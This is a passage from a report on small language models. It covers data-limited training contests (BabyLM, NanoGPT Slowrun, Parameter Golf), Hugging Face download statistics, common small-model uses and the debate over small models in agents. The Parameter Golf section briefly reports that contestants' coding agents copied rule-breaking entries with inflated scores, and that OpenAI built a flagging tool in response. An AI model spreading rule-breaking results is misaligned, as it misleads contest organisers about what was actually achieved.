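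No entry in the feedback track, where small models learned from a larger model's feedback, outperformed the models in the ordinary 100-million-word track. In the organisers' baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model corrected a small model's writing, and the small model trained on the corrections. For the fourth round, in 2026, the organisers merged the two tracks and added one for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from a combined 100 million words.

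### What BabyLM models learn

Many of the tests measure grammar without having the model generate text. In BLiMP, a model receives two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. Another test uses invented verbs. A model chooses between past tenses of "veed", such as "veeded", "ved" and "vode", and its score depends on how closely its preferences match people's. Others check whether a model can track objects moved between boxes, or whether the words it gives a low probability are the ones that people read slowly.

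Models learn a good deal of grammar from this much text. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) tested entries from the 2024 round and found that these models had learned a wide range of constructions, including hard ones. The type of text seems to matter less than the organisers' interest in child-directed speech might suggest. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, compared child-directed speech with Wikipedia text in English, French and German and found no consistent advantage for the speech.

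BabyLM models don't reliably learn new tasks from examples in a prompt. This kept the organisers from replacing fine-tuning with prompting in 2025, which they wanted to do because fine-tuning takes more compute. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for copying patterns from a prompt appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The larger GPT-BERT baseline is trained on only about 1.6 billion, even counting repeats.

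The organisers also left out tests of anything a model could not reasonably learn from the corpus. A good BabyLM score is therefore evidence that 100 million words can teach a model much of English grammar, but not that they are enough to train a model for general use.

### Unlimited compute on a small corpus

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford (2025) studied limited data because developers may eventually have more compute than they can use on new text. Spending on pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3 percent. They looked for the lowest loss they could reach with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute.

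Repeating the text helped at first, but after enough passes the models overfitted, meaning they got better at predicting the training text and worse at predicting other text. Larger models also overfitted. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was 3.75 nats.

Much stronger weight decay solved this problem. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps giving the model a reason for it. Developers usually set it to 0.1. The best setting for the 300-million-parameter model was 1.6, and for the two largest it was 3.2. With these settings the loss fell steadily as the models grew, following

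L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. Doubling the size roughly halves the distance to 3.43 nats, which is the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

Kim and colleagues got below that limit with ensembles. They trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and order of documents, and averaged the scores the models gave to each possible next token. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to beat the estimated limit for a single model. One theory is that text contains many different clues to the next word, and each model happens to learn only some of them.

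Kim and colleagues calculated data efficiency by estimating how much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss, then dividing that estimate by the amount of text they used. The last row of the table shows the limit for infinitely many, infinitely large models.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, best size | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay, 1.4B parameters | – | 2.09× |
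| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Five models with 1.4B parameters each | – | 3.75× |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The factor of 5.17 is the paper's headline result, but it comes from fitting one curve to the limits of several others. The factor of 3.75 is more reliable because it comes from five models that were actually trained. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains. Their fitted curves predict that the gains would continue at trillions of tokens, but they don't know whether this is true.

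The same methods helped with specialised text. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens, with the dataset's original settings, averaged 39.2 percent. This comparison overstates the benefit of ensembles and repetition, because smaller batches alone raised the 4-billion-token model's score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent and might have helped the 73-billion-token model too.

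### The NanoGPT Slowrun

In February 2026 the company Q Labs turned this kind of experiment into a public contest. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) gives every contestant the same 100 million tokens of FineWeb, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Three tracks limit training to 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on eight H100s. The fourth has almost no limit, although Q Labs initially capped it at a week on 64 GPUs.

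The next table gives results up to early May 2026, plus a later one from *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Q Labs and a colleague at Princeton. They published the losses that ordinary models reach after a single pass through 100 million to 2 billion tokens. The last column shows how much text an ordinary model would need to match each result, calculated from those losses and given as a multiple of 100 million tokens.

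| Track | Model | First loss | Best loss | Data efficiency of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 300M at the start | 3.428 | 3.332 | 4.4× |
| One hour | 2.7B at first, 1.4B by April | 3.402 | 3.195 | 6.1× |
| Two hours | Based on the one-hour model | 3.203 | 3.144 | 7.5× |
| Unlimited | 2.7B at first, then ensembles | 3.402 | 3.001 | 12.1× |
| *q0* | Ensemble of 1.8B models | – | 2.987 | 12.9× |

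These factors are not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' much smaller 5.17, because Kim and colleagues' standard method already repeats the text as often as is useful, while the Slowrun's reference models read it once. In *q0*, a single 1.8-billion-parameter model that read the text four times reached a loss of 3.365, which already counts as fourfold data efficiency. The more elaborate methods account for the remaining factor of about three.

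Contestants started with Kim and colleagues' strong weight decay. They also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the model can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Many later gains were small, such as the 0.026 reduction in loss from shuffling the text before every pass. Contestants also ran some of the middle layers several times, a technique also found in Mimir. Muon, the optimiser from the speedrun, worked better than the alternatives that Q Labs tested.

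The best results came from training many models together. Mandal and colleagues found a cheaper way to get them than starting each one from scratch:

1. They start a few separate training runs. In each one, the learning rate begins high, falls over two passes through the text, and then jumps back up.
2. They save a copy of the model each time the learning rate reaches its lowest point. The jump that follows pushes the model towards a different solution, so the copies make different mistakes.
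3. After the first few cycles, each new copy learns from the previous copy's probabilities as well as from the text.
4. They use a small held-out sample of text to decide how much weight each copy's predictions get. Some copies that are poor on their own get a lot of weight because they correct the others' errors.

This method reached a loss of 3.003 with two runs and 256 passes in total. Eight separately trained models with the same number of passes reached 3.048. Without the third step, the loss would have been 3.028. The record of 2.987 took five runs and 960 passes.

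Models with lower loss also answered questions better, though their scores were still modest. The record ensemble scored 49 percent on the ARC-Easy science questions, where guessing gets about 25. It scored 68 percent on PIQA, which asks for the more practical of two ways to do something, so guessing gets 50. Ordinary models needed about 1.6 billion tokens to match its average score on these two tests and a third.

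### Large models for little text, small models for plenty

The Slowrun's most data-efficient entries are large, while the best small models are trained on enormous amounts of text. Qwen3-0.6B had 60,000 training tokens per parameter. The 1.8-billion-parameter models in *q0* had about 0.06 unique tokens per parameter, a millionth as many. The best 256-pass ensemble combined 128 copies, so running it would take about 230 billion parameters, more than GPT-3 had. An ensemble of 16 copies was only slightly worse, but it would still take 29 billion parameters.

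The Chinchilla formula helps explain this. For a 300-million-parameter model trained for one pass over 200 million tokens, both versions of the formula predict that the model's small size adds about 0.5 nats to the loss and the shortage of text adds about 1.9. More parameters can remove only the first amount. Repeated passes, strong weight decay and ensembles, which the formula does not cover, reduce the second by using more compute on the same text. A developer with trillions of tokens can reduce it by training on more text, and can then keep the model small.

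Saving text this way takes a lot of compute. The 960 passes in *q0* come to at least 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND estimate, and the repeated layers add much more. Ai2 used about 10^21 FLOP to train Olmicro 275M, a model that can do some school mathematics, on 620 billion tokens. Training on more text is clearly better for anyone who can download FineWeb. The approach in *q0* makes sense where text is scarce, as in a specialised field or a language with little writing online.

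Small models can still be fairly data-efficient. The Slowrun's 15-minute track began with a 300-million-parameter model that had a data-efficiency factor of 3.8, and BabyLM's GPT-BERT has at most 120 million parameters. Only the highest factors require large models and ensembles.

An ensemble can also generate training text for a single small model. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without a prompt. They then trained a new 300-million-parameter model from scratch on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens.

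| Models with 300 million parameters each | Loss |
|---|---|
| One model, strong weight decay | 3.57 |
| One model, taught by another single model | about 3.43 |
| One model, taught by the ensemble of eight | 3.36 |
| The ensemble of eight | 3.32 |

The student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the compute to run. It also beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained directly on the text. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model with fewer than a billion parameters can learn well from very little text. As with DistilBERT, the developers first had to train a larger system, but a small network could then hold what that system had learned.

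The second row also shows a clear improvement, even though teacher and student were the same size and had access to the same original text. Mixing in the real text seems to have prevented model collapse.

The result may not extend to the largest ensembles. Mandal and colleagues note that their ensemble could be distilled, but they did not try it, so nobody knows how much of a 1.8-billion-parameter ensemble's advantage would remain in a model a sixth the size of one member.

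Distillation also can't add facts that the text never contained. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimates imply about 0.7 bits of knowledge per word of encyclopedias and textbooks. At that rate, 200 million tokens hold roughly 100 million bits, a sixth of what a 300-million-parameter model could store, so the corpus limits the model's knowledge well before the model's size does.

### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf, which ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026, limited the size of the model instead of the amount of training text. An entry's training code and compressed parameters had to fit in 16 million bytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100s. The winner was the entry with the fewest bits per byte on unseen FineWeb text.

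Testing had its own ten-minute limit. The contest's rules on Mintlify did not allow an entry to use training text during the test unless that text also fitted in the 16 megabytes. This excluded a large phrase table like the one used in the speedrun's 6.7-second run.

More than 1,000 people took part, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. The baseline had nine layers, a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 8-bit parameters, and scored 1.2244 bits per byte. The best score by the deadline was 1.058. OpenAI also accepted an entry submitted a day later, which CodeSOTA lists at 1.0565. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed the contest's 2,037 submissions and divided it into three periods:

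| Period | Best score | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 18–23 March | 1.224 → 1.12 | Better testing, 6-bit parameters |
| 23 March – 22 April | 1.12 → 1.064 | Larger vocabulary, repeated layers |
| 23–30 April | 1.064 → 1.058 | Learning during the test |

One of the first big gains required no change to the model. The baseline split the test text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. Contestants instead moved the block forward 64 tokens at a time and scored only the 64 new tokens, each with at least 960 tokens of context before it. This took 16 times as much computation and improved the score, where lower is better, by 0.032.

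Lower precision made room for more parameters. The file holds 16 million parameters at 8 bits each, or about 21 million at 6 bits, and compression can fit more. Contestants used the extra space to add two layers and make the layers wider. They limited the damage from rounding by simulating it during training, so that the model learned to work with rounded parameters. Using one or two bits per parameter generally worked worse than using 6.

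Enlarging the vocabulary to 8,192 tokens also helped. It raised the average token length from 2.4 to 3.7 bytes, although the larger embedding table took up part of the 16 megabytes. Running the same layers more than once, as in the Slowrun, added depth without adding bytes.

The most contentious method was to keep training the model during the test. In the version OpenAI describes, the model predicts a passage and is scored on it, then trains on that passage before moving to the next. This is fair under the rules because the model has no access to the answers in advance. But the score reflects how quickly the model adapts to a document as well as what it had learned before the test.

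### Which techniques worked

Paudel and Sheshappanavar identified 84 techniques and, for each one, compared the average score of entries that used it with the average of entries that did not. This makes almost any technique introduced late look good, because late entries already included earlier improvements. Paudel and Sheshappanavar therefore repeated the comparison using only the 429 entries that scored below 1.10.

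Most of the apparent gains vanished. GPTQ, a popular method for rounding parameters, had seemed to improve scores by 0.155 bits per byte, but among the strong entries, those that used it did slightly worse than those that didn't. Few strong entries went without GPTQ, so this comparison doesn't show that it is useless.

The main exception was n-gram backoff, which mixes the network's predictions with those from a table of phrases and uses a shorter phrase when a longer one has no match. Strong entries that used it scored 0.080 lower on average than those without it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that it helped even models already competitive.

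That conclusion is doubtful. Every entry in the comparison scored below 1.10, so those with n-gram backoff must have averaged less than 1.02, well below the best score that OpenAI accepted. At least some of the evidence therefore comes from scores that contestants reported and OpenAI never confirmed. Only about 20 of the 429 entries used the method. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded scores below 0.9 as probable leaks of test data, but that cutoff would not catch smaller errors.

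Most contestants mentioned using coding agents, which made such errors more likely to spread. OpenAI found that when an entry broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other contestants' agents sometimes copied it. Hundreds of entries arrived on some days, so OpenAI built a Codex-based tool to flag suspicious ones.

A few other techniques kept a smaller advantage of 0.025 to 0.032, including Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer that Ai2 later used in Olmicro, and averaging the parameters from several points in training. None of these comparisons changes one technique at a time, so they are more useful as a list of ideas to test than as measurements of what each adds.

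### Comparing the contests

Parameter Golf reports bits per byte, while the speedrun and Slowrun report nats per GPT-2 token. Converting between them requires the average length of a GPT-2 token, which is roughly four bytes on WebText. For FineWeb, Paudel and Sheshappanavar give average token lengths of 2.4 bytes with a vocabulary of 1,024 and 3.7 bytes with one of 8,192. Extending that trend to GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives 4.8 bytes, which is probably too high because each token added to a vocabulary is rarer than the last. The table therefore uses 4 and 4.8 bytes as rough limits.

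| Result | Nats per token | Bits per byte, at 4.8 to 4 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Speedrun target | 3.28 | 0.99–1.18 |
| Slowrun, 15 minutes | 3.332 | 1.00–1.20 |
| Slowrun, one hour | 3.195 | 0.96–1.15 |
| *q0* | 2.987 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Parameter Golf baseline | – | 1.224 |
| Parameter Golf, best accepted | – | 1.057 |

The best Parameter Golf score would equal the speedrun target if tokens averaged about 4.5 bytes, so the two results are close, but it isn't clear which is better. Both contests use FineWeb, though not necessarily the same sample. The comparison slightly favors the Parameter Golf model, because its score includes what it learned during the test. Its file is about a fifteenth the size of the smallest GPT-2's parameters stored at two bytes each.

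Slowrun results are easier to compare with the speedrun's because both use the same tokenizer. In March 2026 a one-hour Slowrun entry reached a loss of 3.278 nats, just under the speedrun's target, from 100 million tokens. The three-minute speedrun record had used 730 million, and Karpathy's original run 10 billion. A developer with enough compute for many passes and a larger network can therefore reach GPT-2's level of prediction with much less text.

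The two minimums can't be combined, because the Slowrun entry needed more than a billion parameters and the Parameter Golf entries could read as much new text as they could process in ten minutes. No contest has limited both text and size while leaving compute unlimited. Kim and colleagues' distilled model comes closest, with 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens, but its loss was measured on different text.

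Predicting text as well as a small GPT-2 is also a low standard. leon2k2k2k's *Parameter Golf* includes samples that appear to come from a contest model. Given the start of a chocolate cake recipe, the model adds sugar and then continues, "you need to have an infinite wooden cake". The TinyStories models are similar in size and write coherently, but only about a much simpler world.

The loss has to fall much further for harder tasks. Du and colleagues' threshold for exam questions, about 2.2 nats, is only a rough guide for other text and tokenizers. Going from 1 billion to 2 billion tokens lowered the loss of the Slowrun's reference models by only 0.15 nats, and *q0*'s loss is still 2.987.

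## Who uses and builds small models

Small models lost prestige after 2020, but people never stopped using them. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Most of these downloads are of older models that search or label text, or of models for images and sound. Small models that write text, which began to return in 2023, make up only a few percent.

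### What the download figures count

*Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (Bourdois, 2025) reports the highest figure for small models' share of downloads. The site's 50 most downloaded publishers had 36.5 billion downloads up to October 2025, about 80 percent of the total. Among their models whose size Bourdois could determine, those with fewer than a billion parameters received 92.48 percent of downloads. Models with fewer than 100 million parameters, smaller than the smallest GPT-2, received 40 percent.

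In August 2026 Hugging Face reported that models under one billion parameters made up 83 percent of all-time downloads, and models above 100 billion about 1 percent. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* says this figure covers only models that declare a parameter count. Bourdois had filled in missing sizes by hand for the most popular models and left out smaller publishers, so Hugging Face's lower figure doesn't show that small models lost ground.

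Both figures cover more than language models. In Bourdois's data, image models accounted for 21 percent of downloads and audio models for 15 percent. The second most downloaded model on the site classifies sounds. Text encoders, which turn text into numbers or labels, accounted for more than 45 percent, and text generators of all sizes for 9.5 percent. BERT, released in 2018, still made up 64 percent of downloads of Google's models.

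Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, such as a model's configuration file. A program that fetches a model every time it starts can add thousands of downloads, while a company that keeps its own copy adds one, however much it uses the model. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) add in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* that some people download a model repeatedly to raise its count.

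*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) draws on better records. It counts at most one download per user, per model, per day, and finds 2.2 billion between June 2020 and August 2025. The site's public total was 45.4 billion a few weeks later, so roughly 95 percent of those downloads were probably repeats. One source of automated downloads is vLLM, a program for running language models, which fetches the smallest OPT model whenever its developers test their code.

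For their main analysis, Longpre and colleagues also excluded downloads made more than a year after a model's release, because old software keeps fetching old models. Large models rank much higher under this limit. Among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, came first with 2.8 percent of downloads, and a compressed version of Qwen2.5-0.5B came eighth. However, the limit also removes genuine use of older models that still work well.

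The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, because a few very large models pulled up the mean. At least half of the downloads counted in 2025 still went to models under a billion parameters.

### The share that generates text

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 text-generating models released since ChatGPT. It doesn't give a download share for models under a billion parameters, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Models under 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75 percent of downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion accounted for 33.8 percent, which leaves about 41 percent for everything smaller. Models with 1 to 5 billion parameters were nearly as popular as the largest group, so those under a billion had at most 21 percent, and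 probably closer to 10.

| Source | What it counts | Share under 1B | Share that generates text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourdois | All-time downloads from 50 publishers, to October 2025 | 92.48% | 9.5% |
| theCUBE Research, on Hugging Face's figures | All-time downloads of models that declare a size, to August 2026 | 83% | – |
| Friedman | 30 days of downloads of the top 3,000 models, July 2026 | – | 17.6% |
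| Longpre and colleagues | One download per user, model and day, 2025 | At least half | 20.3% |
| Lambert and Brand | Text generators only, November 2023 to March 2026 | About 10%, at most 21% | 100% |

If Lambert and Brand's split held for Bourdois's data, small text generators would account for only 1 or 2 percent of its downloads. This is a rough estimate, because the two samples differ and Lambert and Brand leave out older models such as GPT-2. The share may be growing. In July 2026 Qwen3-0.6B was the only text generator among the ten most downloaded models on the site. Some of its downloads are probably automated too, since Lambert and Brand note that developers often use a small model to test software meant for a whole family of models.

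Figures from paid services have the opposite bias. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, by Mozilla.ai, responds to usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Such data omits models that people run on their own machines. OpenRouter's "small" category also includes models with up to 15 billion parameters, so it is a poor measure of the use of models below one billion.

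### Four common uses

Models with hundreds of millions of parameters mostly help with search, tagging and document processing, according to Hugging Face (2026). The most downloaded of all is a search model with only about 23 million parameters, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It converts each sentence into an embedding of 384 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A search system compares two embeddings, a and b, by the angle between them:

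similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is close to 1 when the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. A search for "How do I get my money back?" can therefore find a page headed "Refunds" even though the two share no words. The system embeds every document once in advance, so the model then has to process only each new query. The model doesn't have to generate text or store many facts, which is why it can be so small.

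People use small models for classification, much as they used BERT in 2018. One popular model labels financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Manuel Romero, an independent developer, made it by fine-tuning a distilled version of RoBERTa. A company that needs only this label for thousands of articles an hour gains little from a model with broader abilities.

Google's FunctionGemma is a version of Gemma 3 270M made for function calling, which means turning a request into a command that other software can carry out. If someone asks a phone to add lunch with Sam at noon on Friday, the model has to choose the calendar function and fill in the title, day and time. The phone's ordinary software then adds the event. The model can work without an internet connection, and the request stays on the phone. The task suits a small model because there are only a few functions to choose from, though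 a single wrong argument, such as the day, still makes the calendar entry wrong.

Small models can also speed up large ones, through a method called speculative decoding. A large model normally runs once for every token it writes. Instead, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one run. Suppose the small model gives its drafted token a probability q and the large model gives the same token p. The system accepts the token with probability

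min(1, p / q)

If the small model gives "stove" a probability of 70 percent and the large model gives it 50 percent, the system keeps a drafted "stove" five times out of seven. When it rejects a token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave a higher probability than the small model did. The final text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

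If each drafted token has a chance α of acceptance, and the small model drafts k at a time, the large model produces on average

(1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens per run. With α at 0.8 and four drafted tokens, that is 3.4 tokens. If drafting each token takes 5 percent as long as a run of the large model, the text appears about 2.8 times as fast. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, used the smallest T5 model to draft for the version with 11 billion parameters. The drafter needs to be right only about the easy tokens, because the large model corrects the others.

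### The dispute over agents

An agent is a program that calls a language model many times to carry out a task, such as fixing a bug or booking a trip. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that small models should handle most of these calls. They count a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device. In 2025 that included most models below about 10 billion parameters.

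Their first premise is that such models are already good enough. Most of an agent's calls are for narrow tasks, such as choosing a tool, filling in its arguments or summarising a page in a fixed format. The agent's own code restricts what the model is asked to do, which leaves much of a large model's ability unused.

This argument is more convincing for models near 10 billion parameters than for those below one billion. The Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters both count as small here, but the larger one is far better at reading and reasoning. Agents also must read search results and the output of other programs, and even models with 7 billion parameters can fail to use a passage that contains the answer.

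The second premise is that small models fit better into an agent. Developers can fine-tune one quickly, using the agent's logs of past calls as training examples, teach it to follow a format reliably, and use different models for different steps. But they then have to maintain a separate model for each task again. That work is probably worthwhile for a company that makes the same kind of call millions of times, but not for one that is still changing what its agent does.

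The third premise is that small models are cheaper. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as a 70-billion-parameter one. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge the counterargument that a central service can spread its costs over many customers. Friedman similarly argues that large cloud companies can keep their chips busy by combining demand for thousands of models. Alphabet reported cutting the cost of serving its Gemini models by 78 percent during 2025, so large models are getting cheaper too.

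The cost of a call also matters less than the cost of a finished task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes 36 percent of tasks, while one that is right 99 percent of the time finishes 82 percent. If each attempt at the task costs 0.1 with the small model and 1 with the large one, and the agent retries until it succeeds, a finished task costs an average of 0.28 with the small model and 1.22 with the large one. The small model is therefore much cheaper, provided that failures are obvious and harmless.

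But a person may have to notice each failure and clean up after it. The small model fails about 1.8 times per finished task and the large one 0.2 times. If each failure costs more than about 0.6, which is less than the cost of one attempt by the large model, the large model is cheaper overall. Small models are therefore better suited to steps whose results software can check, for example by testing whether a command is valid, than to long tasks where mistakes can go unnoticed.

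Large models do better on difficult work in 2026 agent tests. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each completed 69 percent of the tasks, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Their developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, publish almost no models below 70 billion parameters. This is consistent with the argument of Belcak and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with routine steps and accept that an agent can call a large model for the rest. theCUBE Research likewise expects companies to use large models for complex planning and small ones for frequent, simple requests. The amount of work left for small models depends on the job, and the case for models below a billion parameters still rests mostly on tasks like the phone commands above.

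### Who builds them

The companies that release new small text generators also build much larger models. Meta designed MobileLLM for phones, and Google and Alibaba include small models in families that extend to tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. A developer can try an idea on a small Qwen model and move to a larger one with few changes. By August 2026 other people had published 151,448 models based on Qwen (The AI Wire, *Hugging Face Hub analysis*, 2026). Many of these are only existing models converted to another format. Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running compressed models on ordinary computers.

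Universities account for 21 percent of the downloads in Bourdois's data. The site's most downloaded account is sentence-transformers, which publishes all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and came from a university laboratory in Darmstadt. Bourdois found that university models are a real alternative to companies' models between 5 and 500 million parameters.

Academics also need models they can train more than once. To find out whether a particular kind of text causes an ability, a researcher has to train one model with that text and another without it. Few universities could have done that with BLOOM, but a group with one eight-GPU machine could train ten versions of the smallest Olmicro in under two weeks.

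Individuals account for another 12 percent of downloads, mostly with fine-tuned or converted versions of models that others trained. Their work often stops after a few years. Of the 16 individuals among the 50 publishers, only six released anything new in 2025.

Some individuals now build small language models, such as Lyra-326M, which appeared in December 2026, with a single consumer GPU. They choose this size because one GPU can train it in days. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 326 million parameters should train on 6.5 billion tokens, which takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. A GPU that sustains 5 × 10^13 FLOP per second would finish in three days, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained by the same rule would take nearly four years.

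The same GPU would need about 10 months to train the smaller model on 2,000 tokens per parameter, the ratio Ai2 used for Olmicro. One person can therefore train a model of GPT-2's size from scratch, but can't easily match the very long training used for the best small models.

### Where the money and attention go

Most of the industry's money does not go to small models. Friedman reports that Microsoft expected to spend about $190 billion on capital investment in 2026, and Alphabet between $175 and $185 billion, mainly on technical infrastructure. This money pays for both training and running models, including some small ones. But an embedding model needs so little computation per request that even billions of downloads may create little demand for new data centres. A large model with far fewer downloads can bring in much more revenue.

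The models that Hugging Face users "like" most are mostly not the ones they download most. In 2026 only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded. None of the 25 most downloaded was released that year. Thirteen are dated 2022, and some of those may be older, because Hugging Face didn't record creation dates before then. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months but had only 5,156 likes in total. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, received more than 13,000 likes in its first month.
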